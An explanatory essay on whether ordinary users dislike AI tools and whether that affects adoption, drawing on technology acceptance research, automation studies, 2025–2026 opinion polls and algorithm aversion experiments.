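# Do ordinary users dislike AI tools, and does it affect adoption?

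## Disliking, using and adopting a tool

An AI tool is a product whose main function comes from a trained model, such as a chatbot, a summary at the top of search results, or a writing assistant in an email program. Most people who encounter these tools are ordinary users, meaning they have no training in building software and aren't paid to evaluate it. Many of them express a poor opinion of AI in polls, yet a growing number use it. In the 1980s, researchers studied why office workers accepted some computer systems but not others, and much of the vocabulary for discussing whether people like and adopt AI tools comes from their work.

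"Dislike" and "adoption" (taking a tool into use) each cover several things, so a single yes or no on whether ordinary users dislike AI tools and whether this affects adoption would be misleading. For example, someone who tells a pollster that AI will harm the country has not given an opinion of the chatbot on her phone. If she opens that chatbot once out of curiosity, a company selling subscriptions would not count that as adoption.

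### Four objects of dislike

People can dislike AI's effects on society, such as lost jobs or large numbers of fake pictures, or the companies behind it, for how they gathered their data or how much power they hold. They can also dislike a particular tool because it is slow, often wrong or hard to control. Some may object when the maker of software they already use adds an AI feature and turns it on without asking.

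Marta, an invented bookkeeper, works for a small building firm. She thinks AI will make it harder for her son to find a first job, and she distrusts the company that makes the best-known chatbot. She still pays that company every month because the chatbot drafts letters to late-paying customers better than she does. Her employer requires her to use an AI feature that reads invoices, and she uses it forty times a day, though she finds it clumsy. Her search engine now puts AI summaries above the results. She reads them and considers them accurate enough, but resents that nobody asked whether she wanted them. Her sister showed her a picture generator, which she liked very much, but she has never opened it since because she has no use for pictures.

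Marta dislikes AI in all four ways but uses it heavily. She doesn't use the one tool she likes without reservation.

The four dislikes should also have different effects when they do change behaviour. People who dislike a clumsy tool can stop using it. Those who dislike a company may only switch to a rival, without changing total AI use. Worry about society may affect how people vote but not what they install. People annoyed by a feature they didn't ask for turn it off, if the maker lets them.

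### Stages of adoption

The stages of adoption include trial, regular use, payment and delegation, and evidence about one is weak evidence about another. Trial means using a tool once or a few times, while regular use means using it habitually. Delegation means handing a whole task to the tool and then accepting or checking the result. AI agents, which are tools that carry out tasks with several steps, such as placing an order, exist for this purpose. People don't have to go through these stages in order. Someone can delegate on a free plan, or pay for a subscription and forget about it.

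Different factors affect whether people start using a tool and whether they keep using it. *User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, 2003), which compares theories about why people take up software, describes a 1999 study by Karahanna and colleagues that compared new and experienced users of a technology. Five things predicted adoption among newcomers: an advantage over the old way of working, ease of use, the chance to try the software out, results that were easy to demonstrate, and seeing other people use it. Only two things predicted use among experienced users: the advantage over the old way and the effect on their standing with others. A free trial and a simple first screen may therefore greatly increase the number of people who try an AI tool but barely increase the number who keep using it.

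Use may also be voluntary or required. Venkatesh and colleagues first studied four workplaces that were introducing new systems. Use was optional at two of them and required at the other two. Employees rated how voluntary their use felt on a scale from 1 to 7, averaging about 6.5 at the optional sites and about 1.5 at the required ones. The opinions of bosses and colleagues affected people's intentions only where use was required, and even there the effect had disappeared after three months. Employees' intentions predicted how long they spent in the system about as well at the required sites as at the optional ones, so compulsion still left some room for personal inclination.

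People often use AI features without having chosen them or been told to use them. For example, someone may read an AI summary that appears by default, meaning that it appears unless they change a setting.

### What people say and what they choose

Stated preferences are what people say they want, while revealed preferences are what their choices suggest they want. The idea of revealed preference comes from economics, where Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to work out consumers' tastes from what they buy. Polls provide evidence of stated preferences about AI, and usage logs, sales and cancellations provide evidence of revealed ones. Revealed preferences are not necessarily a more accurate guide to what people want.

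Survey answers are an imperfect guide to whether people will use AI tools. Answering a pollster doesn't commit anyone to anything, and respondents may have different things in mind when they hear "AI", such as a killer robot or a spelling checker. People are also poor at predicting their own behaviour, so someone who says "I would never use that" may use the tool once it would save them an afternoon.

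But a choice shows only what someone preferred among the options she had, at the price she faced. If a search engine offers no way to turn off its summaries, Marta's reading them is almost no evidence that she wants them. Her use of the invoice reader reflects her employer's preference. And some preferences can't show up in an individual's choices at all. A student may use a chatbot because all her classmates do, yet sincerely prefer a school where nobody did. That isn't hypocritical, because she can choose only her own tools.

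People's choices about AI tools are most informative when they have a real alternative and the choice involves some sacrifice or risk. For example, they might pay for a tool, cancel it, search for the setting that turns it off, or give it a task where failure would hurt them. Such evidence is scarcer than polls or user counts.

### The technology acceptance model

The technology acceptance model (TAM) is the best-known account of how opinions of software lead to its use. As summarised in *Technology Acceptance Model* (Marikyan and Papagiannidis, 2023), acceptance follows from a person's intention to use a system. That intention follows from two beliefs, either of which can be wrong. Perceived usefulness is the degree to which she believes the system would improve her performance at work, and perceived ease of use is the degree to which she believes using it would take no effort.

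Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, wrote a questionnaire for each belief and tested them in two studies. In the first, 112 employees of an IBM laboratory in Toronto rated an email system and a text editor and reported how much they used them. In the second, 40 evening business students in Boston spent about an hour with each of two graphics programs and predicted how much they would use them if they had them at work. A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly.

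| Study | What Davis measured as use | Correlation with usefulness | Correlation with ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM employees | Current use, as they reported it | .63 | .45 |
| Business students | Future use, as they predicted it | .85 | .59 |

Among the IBM employees, usefulness shared about 40 percent of its variation with reported use, and ease shared about 20 percent. These percentages are the squares of the correlations.

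Davis argued that usefulness matters much more than ease of use because people choose software for what it does. They will put up with an awkward program if it performs a function they need, but ease of use can't make up for the lack of such a function. His regressions, which separate the contributions of the two beliefs, also suggested that ease matters largely because it makes a program seem more useful, since a program that takes less effort to run leaves more effort for the job.

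Ease of use also matters less with practice. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989), in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, followed 107 students who were new to a word processor. Ease had a small effect on their intentions to use it at first, and that effect subsided over the 14 weeks of the study. By the end, usefulness explained more than half of the variation in intention. Venkatesh and colleagues found a similar decline at the sites where use was voluntary. The weight of ease there fell from .22 just after training to .03 a month later.

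Ease of use may still matter to ordinary users of AI tools. The people in these studies were employees or students, and many had training or months of experience. Such data mostly leave out people who try a tool without training or pressure from a manager and give up within minutes.

Venkatesh and colleagues combined TAM with seven competing models to form its successor, the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT). Three of its four main factors affect the intention to use a system. Performance expectancy is close to TAM's perceived usefulness, effort expectancy is close to perceived ease of use, and social influence is a person's belief that people who matter to them think they should use the system. The fourth factor, facilitating conditions, is the help and equipment that make use possible, and it affects use directly. The strength of these effects depends on age, gender,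 experience and whether use is voluntary.

Venkatesh and colleagues tested the theory on 215 employees at the four workplaces, with questionnaires after training, one month later and three months later, and then on another 133 at two more firms. They found that UTAUT explains about 70 percent of the variation in intention to use a tool. But that figure comes from pooling the three rounds, which counts each employee three times, and from letting age, gender, experience and whether use was compulsory modify the main effects in many combinations. The main effects alone explained 27 percent in the same pooled data from the first four workplaces. The full model explained a little under half of the variation in actual use.

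Liking, measured as attitude, had a weight of .55 on intention at the voluntary sites just after training, in a model whose only other factor was social pressure. The weight fell to .04 in a model that also included perceived usefulness and people's sense of control over using the system. Venkatesh and colleagues concluded that the apparent effect of attitude was spurious, a by-product of usefulness and ease, and left attitude out of UTAUT.

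Dislike may still do harm despite this result. If people dislike a tool because it doesn't help them, the dislike and the low usefulness rating are hard to tell apart, and the regression attributes the effect to usefulness. Dislike could also lower the rating itself, if someone who distrusts a company rates its product as less useful. The samples were small, too, and Venkatesh and colleagues put their chance of detecting a small effect at under 50 percent. Most importantly, their attitude questions asked about one system at work, for example whether working with it was fun, and not about the company that made the software or its effect on society. The result therefore applies to only one of Marta's four dislikes, her dislike of the clumsy invoice reader, and even there it implies that her opinion of the reader's usefulness is the better guide to what she intends to do.

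### Reported use and actual use

The main objection to this research is that much of it did not observe people using the technology. Davis's IBM employees reported their own use, and his students predicted theirs. *Does the technology acceptance model predict actual use?* (Turner, Kitchenham and colleagues, 2010) reviewed the later literature and found that researchers usually validate the model against people's intention to use a technology instead of their actual use. In the studies that had measured use, intention predicted it reasonably well, but the model's two central beliefs, that a technology is useful and that it is easy to use, predicted it less reliably.

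Self-reports of use can be very inaccurate. In *Biases in Retrospective Self-Reports of Time Use*, Collopy (1996) compared the estimates of 401 managers and professionals with computer records. Respondents reported 3.9 hours of use a day, while the records showed 2.7 hours of active use. But the records also showed 4.0 hours of total connection time, so respondents may have been estimating connection time rather than active use. Researchers also define use differently. In *Measuring System Usage*, Straub, Limayem and Karahanna-Evaristo (1995) complained that studies measured it in such different ways that their findings couldn't be properly compared.

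When the same person reports both her opinion of a tool and how much she uses it, her wish to be consistent can also create a correlation by itself. Someone who has called an email system useful is inclined to say that she uses it a lot. Szajna (1996), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, avoided this problem by recording people's use of an email system 15 weeks after asking about their beliefs and intentions. She found TAM valuable for predicting intentions, but warned that self-reported use may not be a substitute for measured use.

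The objection weakens the older findings but does not overturn them. Venkatesh and colleagues measured use from system logs, on systems that signed idle users out after 5 to 15 minutes, and intention still explained over a third of the variation in logged time. That is a solid link, though it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Survey answers about whether people intend to use or avoid an AI tool deserve about the same confidence as a guide to what they will do.

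### Refusing a tool and relying on it too much

A higher adoption count is not always better, as engineers who study pilots and plant operators have long known. These engineers study automation, in which a machine performs all or part of a function "previously carried out by a human", in the wording quoted in Taylor's *What to Automate* (2013). In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished two problems with how people use automation. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that people stop monitoring it or let it bias their decisions.

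*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes cases of both over-reliance on automation and rejection of it. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

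Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which can outnumber true ones even when the detector is good. Suppose a fault occurs in one case out of 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in one percent of the healthy cases. There will be about ten false alarms for every true one. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly to her experience, but she will eventually ignore a true one. Other disuse depends less on how often the machine has been wrong. In algorithm aversion, people give a machine's judgment less weight than an equally good or worse human one.

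Parasuraman and Riley also described automation abuse, in which designers automate a function, and managers install the result, without due regard for how it affects the performance of the people involved. Abuse can lead those people into misuse or disuse.

Disuse means not using a tool that would have helped, and somebody has to establish that it would have helped before calling a reluctant user mistaken. Marta's neglect of the picture generator is not disuse, because she needs no pictures. People can also misuse a tool they dislike. Late on a Friday, with sixty invoices left, Marta may approve everything the clumsy invoice reader has entered without looking at any of it.

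## How the public has felt about computers and AI

Americans had opinions about computers before most of them had used one. In 1963 Robert Lee, a researcher at IBM, surveyed about 3,000 adults across the United States, publishing the results in 1970 as *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution*. He asked respondents whether they agreed or disagreed with a list of statements about computers, then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups statements people tend to answer alike.

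Lee found two such groups of statements. One described the computer as a beneficial tool for science and business. The other described it as an awesome thinking machine that could do what only human minds had done before and was rather frightening. The two attitudes were largely independent, so people who thought computers useful were about as likely as others to find them frightening.

A single scale from dislike to like measures mixed opinions poorly. A respondent who finds computers both very useful and very frightening lands in the middle, next to someone who has no feelings about them. Many polls about AI still use such a scale.

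In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies and *Time* magazine polled about 1,000 adults by telephone for *A National Survey of the Public's Attitudes Toward Computers*. By then computers had reached ordinary life, mainly through bills and official records. Most respondents expected benefits from computers, but many worried about depending on them too much and about how organisations might use the information they held. Wrong bills were a common complaint. Few respondents had chosen to deal with a computer that their bank or electricity company used, so their dislike had little chance to affect adoption.

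Perry Morrison's *A Survey of Attitudes Toward Computers* (1983) compared Australian attitudes with the earlier American findings. It reported similar concerns and some further ones, particularly about lost jobs and how much control computers might gain over people's lives.

### Computer anxiety

As computers moved onto people's desks in the 1980s, psychologists began to study how people felt about having to use them. Computer anxiety is fear or unease at using a computer or at the thought of it. In *Assessing Computer Anxiety*, Heinssen, Glass and Knight (1987) measured it among psychology students with a 19-statement questionnaire. One statement was about hesitating to use a computer for fear of making mistakes that the student couldn't correct. Many later studies also relied on students, who are younger than the general public.

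People who were anxious about computers generally had less experience with them. In *Computer Anxiety and Its Correlates*, Chua, Chen and Wong (1999) combined earlier studies and confirmed this link, but couldn't determine how strong it was. They also found that the questionnaires used to measure computer anxiety were reliable but not compatible with one another.

A correlation between computer experience and lower anxiety can't show whether practice calms people or anxious people avoid computers. Rosen and Maguire (1990), in *Myths and Realities of Computerphobia*, argued that experience alone didn't cure computerphobia, which makes sense if each session goes badly and confirms the person's fears. Nearly every poll that compares AI users with non-users has the same problem separating cause from effect.

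Anxiety seems to have affected adoption mostly through ease of use. Venkatesh and colleagues measured it in the workplace studies behind their theory of technology acceptance. After accounting for how easy a system was to use, they found that anxiety had no separate effect on people's intention to use it.

### Chatbot use and opinions of AI in the United States

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 about their use and opinions of AI (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Forty-nine percent said they use chatbots such as ChatGPT, and 24 percent said they use one daily. In 2024, when Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot rather than whether they ever use one, 33 percent said they had. The older wording also counted people who had tried a chatbot and given up, so the new wording probably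 doesn't exaggerate the growth.

The same respondents were more pessimistic than optimistic about AI. Forty percent expected it to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16 percent expected a positive one. They were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31 percent expecting a negative effect and 23 percent a positive one. Most of the others expected equal good and bad effects or weren't sure. Sixty-three percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 percent too slowly. Seventy-one percent thought more use of AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3 percent thought it would be more secure.

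People's accounts of what chatbots do for them are much more favourable. Thirty percent of adults said chatbots help their productivity, 5 percent said chatbots hurt it, and 14 percent said neither. The other 51 percent don't use chatbots. Among users alone, that works out to about 61 percent who feel helped, about 10 percent who feel hurt, and about 29 percent who say neither. Users who feel helped therefore outnumber those who feel hurt by six to one, while in the same survey people who expect harm to society outnumber those who expect good by five to two.

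Users are less impressed with chatbots in other respects. Forty-three percent say chatbots help their creativity, while 22 percent say they hurt it. On relationships, slightly more users report harm than help, and most report neither.

Users report even more satisfaction with the tools at work in other surveys. In a 2025 round of the University of South Carolina's tracking survey, 80 percent of users said AI made them more productive, up 20 points in a year. Some of the difference may be because Pew offered a neutral answer, which nearly three in ten users chose.

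Little of the public's pessimism about AI is the older kind of anxiety about using computers. About one adult in ten told Pew that they use chatbots but feel little or no confidence in doing so. That is roughly a fifth of chatbot users, though the most nervous people may not use chatbots at all.

#### Young adults

In Gottfried and colleagues' detailed results, the income groups that use AI most are also the most hopeful about it, as we would expect if using AI made people like it. The same is roughly true for gender, but not for age.

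| Group | Use chatbots | Expect a negative effect on society | Expect a negative effect on themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 37% |
| Ages 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 30% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 28% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 28% |
| Lower income | 41% | 40% | 32% |
| Middle income | 49% | 42% | 32% |
| Upper income | 66% | 33% | 24% |
| Men | 50% | 36% | 27% |
| Women | 47% | 43% | 33% |

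Adults under 30 and adults with upper incomes use chatbots at the same rate, but the younger adults are 15 points more likely to expect harm to society. Some of the difference between young and old comes from uncertainty, since 21 percent of people aged 65 and over weren't sure about the effect on society, compared with 8 percent of those under 30. But people in their thirties and forties use chatbots almost as much as those under 30 and are clearly less pessimistic, so neither uncertainty nor the amount of use can fully explain the differences in opinion.

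Young people's experience of the tools doesn't explain much of it either. Pew found that opinions of what chatbots do for productivity and relationships differ little by age. They differ more on creativity, where 25 percent of under-30s say chatbots help and 20 percent say they hurt. Fortune (2026) reports that Generation Z, the cohort born from the late 1990s, gives AI the lowest satisfaction score of any generation. But that score is 69 out of 100 on the American Customer Satisfaction Index, which doesn't suggest strong dislike. Generation Z is also the most likely generation to think that AI will open up financial opportunities for them.

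Young adults' distinctive worries are more often about the world they will live in. Pew surveyed another 5,273 adults in October 2026 and found that the share expecting AI to harm the environment and school education had risen sharply, and that young adults drove the rise (Gottfried, Anderson and Park, 2026, *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*). A survey by Gallup and Bentley University also found that young adults had become more sceptical in 2026 about AI's overall impact and its effect on jobs.

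### Trends and other countries

American opinion of AI has become more negative over five years, though not steadily. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited respondents at random. In Pew's survey of June 2026, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. Pew's 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave examples such as recognising speech, so a little of the change may come from the wording. Many in both parties were mainly concerned, including 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans.

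In Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, by contrast, attitudes improved for two years before they cooled in 2026. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found little change during the second half of 2025. The share of adults who thought AI would make society worse over the next 20 years was 51 percent in August and 54 percent in November. The share who expected it to make society better stayed at 37 percent.

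AI use grew throughout this period. The share of adults who told NORC they never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51 percent in April 2025 to 38 percent in November. Public opinion of AI didn't prevent this growth, although use might have grown faster if people had liked AI more.

Outside the United States, many people are more hopeful about AI. Gallup and Microsoft surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries between April and July 2026. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighed concern across these countries, but that worry was high in Western ones. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in every surveyed country except the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

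In the same month, Pew published a survey of 37 countries whose headline seemed to contradict Gallup's. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that people had mixed feelings about AI in general but were pessimistic about jobs and economic inequality. The two organisations may not have covered the same countries, but both results can easily be true regardless, because Gallup's headline was about people's feelings towards AI and Pew's was about its economic effects. Gallup's results also varied with what people were asked about. In 25 countries, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, but most expected it to benefit their country in only 18. In the United States, Pew also found that people were more hopeful about themselves than about society.

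An earlier Pew Research Center survey, conducted in 25 countries in spring 2025, let people answer that they were equally concerned and excited about AI. A median of 42 percent across the countries gave that answer, while 34 percent were more concerned than excited and 16 percent were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned ranged from 16 percent in South Korea to about half in the United States and Italy.

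For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. They found that 66 percent used AI regularly but only 46 percent were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries they had also surveyed in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, trust had fallen while use rose. They finished surveying in January 2025, so their figures predate most of the tools people use now.

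Estimates of how many people use AI also vary widely. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that more than a third of adults in its 38 member countries had used generative AI in the previous three months. Microsoft estimated that 27.5 percent of working-age people in developed countries used it in the first quarter of 2026 (The Star, *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*, 2026). Yet Gallup found that 43 percent of people in the median country used AI every day (Gault, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, 2026).

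These figures can't all describe the same behaviour. People may misremember their use, as office workers did when Collopy compared their estimates of computer time with the records. They may also count different things as AI. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, warn that a question that is clear in one country may confuse people in another, and that many people have heard of AI but never used it. Small differences between countries therefore deserve little weight.

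### Explaining high use and low regard

In October 2026, Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review addressed the contrast in *People really hate AI, so why can't they get enough?* The article opens with the head of an AI start-up telling him that the firm calls itself a "self-hating" AI company. Heaven argued that people hate the way companies relentlessly push AI into every part of life more than they hate the technology itself. Unlike with social media, he thought, consumers still have some influence because they have alternatives and politicians are willing to regulate.

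Pew found that ChatGPT use among US adults has more than doubled since 2023, from 18 to 44 percent. Heaven's article incorrectly reports that growth for chatbots in general, which it says half of US adults use. Pew's comparison for all chatbots starts at 33 percent in 2024, so their use has grown, but less steeply than the article implies.

The contrast has several rival explanations. The pollsters' wording may create it. One group of people may use AI while another dislikes it. People may like the tools well enough but object to the companies or to AI's social effects, which is close to Heaven's view. Or people may use AI because they can hardly avoid it.

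#### Wording

Americans' answers depend heavily on the options a survey question offers. Gallup asked in 2025 whether AI was just the latest in a long line of technologies that people would learn to use to improve their lives, or something very different that threatened to harm them. The two answers tied, according to BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025). The table compares this result with four others from the United States. The last column shows the share of negative answers among people who took a side.

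| Poll | Choice | Negative | Positive | All others | Negative, of those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% | 39% | 85% |
| Pew, February 2026 | Bad or good effect on society | 40% | 16% | 44% | 71% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | More harm or more good | 55% | 34% | 11% | 62% |
| NORC, November 2025 | Society worse or better | 54% | 37% | 9% | 59% |
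| Gallup, 2025 | New kind of threat or latest advance | 49% | 49% | 2% | 50% |

Pew's February question and NORC's are almost the same, since both are about AI's effect on society over 20 years. But Pew let people answer that the good and the bad would be equal, and 31 percent did. NORC's only middle answer was that AI wouldn't make much difference, which few people believe. NORC's positive share is 21 points higher than Pew's, while its negative share is 14 points higher. If the two samples are comparable, people with mixed feelings lean slightly towards hope when they have to choose, so offering them a middle answer makes the public look more hostile than it is.

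Roser found more negative than positive answers in all five surveys he compared, so the wording doesn't create the hostility. Strong feelings were also mostly negative. In an Ipsos poll from October 2026, 17 percent of Americans called AI extremely bad for society and 2 percent called it extremely good.

Forcing a choice can also conceal mixed feelings. Google and the research firm Ipsos asked people in an international poll to choose between excitement and concern, and only 14 percent of heavy AI users chose concern. Gallup found that 68 percent of daily users in the United States were worried, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). The samples differ, and Americans worry more than most. But a heavy user who is worried but excited on balance would count as excited in the first poll and as worried in the second.

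Surveys that ask about hope and worry separately show that many people feel both. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 59 percent of respondents worldwide said that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, and 52 percent said the products made them nervous. These add up to 111 percent, so at least 11 percent said both. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey in 32 countries, found that excitement and nervousness were almost equally common and that the same people often felt both.

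The word "AI" also means different things to different people. When Pew asked what technology first came to mind, about three in ten adults named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*. Some answers about AI's future may therefore have little to do with chatbots.

#### Two separate groups

AI use could be high and regard for it low simply because the people who use it are not the people who dislike it. Heaven considered this explanation unlikely, according to a summary of the article in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). National totals can't show whether the two groups overlap, because the 49 percent who use chatbots and the 40 percent who expect harm could be entirely different people. NORC's survey of 1,090 adults in November 2025 is more useful because it reports opinions separately for people who use AI more and less in their personal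 lives.

| Personal use of AI | Share of adults | Trust its information some or a lot | Expect it to make society better | Expect it to make society worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 21% | 80% | 66% | 31% |
| Weekly | 16% | 73% | 50% | 47% |
| Occasional | 26% | 56% | 30% | 63% |
| Never | 38% | 20% | 19% | 65% |

Adults who expect AI to make society worse are less likely than other adults to use it, but more than half of them still do. Daily users are more than three times as likely as people who never use AI to expect it to make society better. However, about 30 percent of all adults use AI at least occasionally and expect it to make society worse, while about 25 percent expect the same and never use it. These estimates come from multiplying each group's share of adults by the share of that group who are pessimists. Users therefore make up about 55 percent of the pessimists, compared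 with about 71 percent of everyone else.

Much of the overlap between pessimists and users comes from occasional users. About a quarter of the pessimists are weekly or daily users. The sample includes only about 230 daily users, so their percentages could easily be several points off. But an error that small wouldn't remove the overlap, and Begeek's figure for worried daily users also suggests that it exists.

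Research World's *Trusting the Machine, Fearing the Consequences* (2026), which describes a survey of 40,000 consumers, distinguishes "hesitant users", who use AI despite reservations, from "active resistors". It lists the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan among the countries with more of both groups.

Within countries, people who use AI more generally trust it more and feel better about it, as Gault reports from Gallup's survey. Heaven noted that countries with higher adoption tend to have more negative views, but this doesn't mean that using AI makes a person more negative. Rich countries may have both more users and more people who worry about AI, for reasons unrelated to the tools' effects on users.

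The pattern within countries also doesn't prove that using AI makes people positive about it. NORC suggested that familiarity with AI appears to build confidence. Diego-Rosell was more careful, telling Gault, "The biggest unanswered question is causality." People who already trust AI may be more willing to use it. NORC's and Gallup's surveys don't follow the same people from before their first use, so, like the early studies of computer anxiety, they can't show which explanation is right.

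#### Companies and social effects

Many people seem to resemble Marta, the bookkeeper who pays for a chatbot while fearing for her son's job. Among the occasional users NORC surveyed, 56 percent trust AI's information at least somewhat and 63 percent expect AI to make society worse. Those shares add up to 119 percent, so at least 19 percent of occasional users hold both opinions.

People's use of AI is also more closely related to their trust in it than to their expectations of its effect on society. Trust in AI's information differs by 60 points between daily users and people who never use it, while the share expecting AI to make society better differs by 47 points. This pattern would appear if people decided whether to use AI mainly by what it did for them, but also if using AI changed their trust more than their expectations for society.

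About six in ten adults told Pew they weren't confident in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. People can also act on their objections without giving up chatbots, for example by opposing data centres. In May 2026, 71 percent of US adults told Gallup they would oppose a new AI data centre in their area, compared with 53 percent who would oppose a nuclear power plant. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance.

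But this evidence doesn't show Heaven's more specific claim, that people resent being pushed. A person may distrust AI companies because of privacy or the jobs they expect to disappear, without minding how the companies promote their products. To test the claim, a pollster would have to ask about promotion and unwanted features separately from privacy and jobs.

Heaven is also too uncritical of the tools. Only 5 percent of adults told NORC they trusted AI's information a lot, and half had little or no trust in it. Many users seem to see a chatbot as something like a knowledgeable acquaintance who sometimes makes things up, and they find it worth asking but are far from admiring it.

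#### Use that is hard to avoid

Some AI use is weak evidence of what people want. Sixty percent of US adults told Pew they read the AI summaries that appear by default at the top of search results, compared with 49 percent who use chatbots. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, 20 percent found the summaries extremely or very useful, 52 percent somewhat useful, and 28 percent not too useful or not useful at all. A product with ratings like these could still gain a very large number of users by appearing at the top of a page they already visit.

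People may also have little choice about using AI at work. Thirty-eight percent of employed adults told Pew they use chatbots for tasks at work, but this doesn't show how many were expected to by their employers. NORC found that 23 percent of adults used AI daily at work, and nearly as many, 21 percent, used it daily in their personal lives. Employers' requirements can't directly explain the personal use.

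Chatbots are also easier to avoid than summaries, because people generally have to open one and type something. A quarter of US adults use chatbots for fun or entertainment, and a fifth use them to get medical advice, uses that few employers would require. Some people may still feel social pressure to use them, such as a student whose classmates all use a chatbot, but pollsters seldom ask about this.

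The gap between how often people encounter AI and how often they use chatbots gives a rough idea of how much this explanation covers. Nearly four in ten US adults told Pew they interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 16 percent use chatbots that often. Many of the others probably encounter AI in other products, such as search engines, phones or smart speakers.

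## Why people reject or prefer a machine's judgment

Polls about AI can't show whether people would reject a machine's advice when it is as good as a person's, because pollsters don't control how good the machine is or what respondents know about it. Psychologists can control both in experiments, where they give people a task with a known answer, offer help from a person or a machine, and record whose help people use. The two best-known papers seem to contradict each other. In one, people abandoned a statistical model that forecast better than they did. In the other, people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from a machine.

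### Watching a model make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave the reluctance to use good algorithms its usual name and reported five studies testing one cause of it. In the first, 361 people at a university laboratory played the role of a business school admissions officer. They saw eight facts about a real former student, such as test scores, work experience and interview quality, and predicted what percentage of the class the student had outperformed. The researchers had built a statistical model to make this prediction from the same facts, and they told participants it was sophisticated.

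The researchers then randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned after each how the student had done. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the same feedback. A third made its own forecasts and also saw the model's. The last group skipped this stage, so its members didn't know how accurate they or the model were.

Finally, everyone forecast the success of 10 more students. Before starting, they had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten. They earned a dollar for each counted forecast that was within 5 percentiles of the truth.

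In every group, betting on the model would have earned participants more than betting on their own forecasts, with an average of $1.78 compared with $1.38. But people who had watched the model make forecasts were much less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. The effect also appeared when participants instead ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, and when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts.

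| Study | Task | Alternative to the model | Model's average error | People's average error | Drop in choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Students' success | Own forecasts | 23 percentiles | 27 percentiles | About 40 points |
| 3a | Airline passengers | Own forecasts | 4.3 ranks | 8.5 ranks | About 13 points |
| 3b | Airline passengers | Own forecasts | 4.4 ranks | 8.3 ranks | About 15 points |
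| 4 | Students' success | Another person's forecasts | 23 percentiles | 27 percentiles | About 23 points |

The last column compares people who had seen both sets of forecasts with people who had not seen the model's. Its figures are estimates calculated from the significance tests, so they could be off by a few points. The remaining study, Study 2, showed everyone both sets of forecasts and varied only how the bonus worked.

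Across the five studies, 83 percent of people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. They were still less likely to choose it than people who had never seen its forecasts, although the difference in the smaller airline study could have been due to chance. In the first study, nearly a third of those who saw both sets did not see the model do better, so some of them had a fair reason to rely on their own judgment.

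Many people also kept using the model after seeing it make mistakes. In the larger airline study, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among these, 55 percent of those who had seen the model make mistakes still chose it, compared with 63 percent of those who hadn't.

### Why a machine's mistake costs more trust

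People lost confidence in the model after watching it forecast, but mostly kept their confidence in themselves, even though their own errors were larger than the model's. In the first study, participants who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 on a five-point scale, while those who had seen only the model's results rated it at 2.49. Confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the first group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance.

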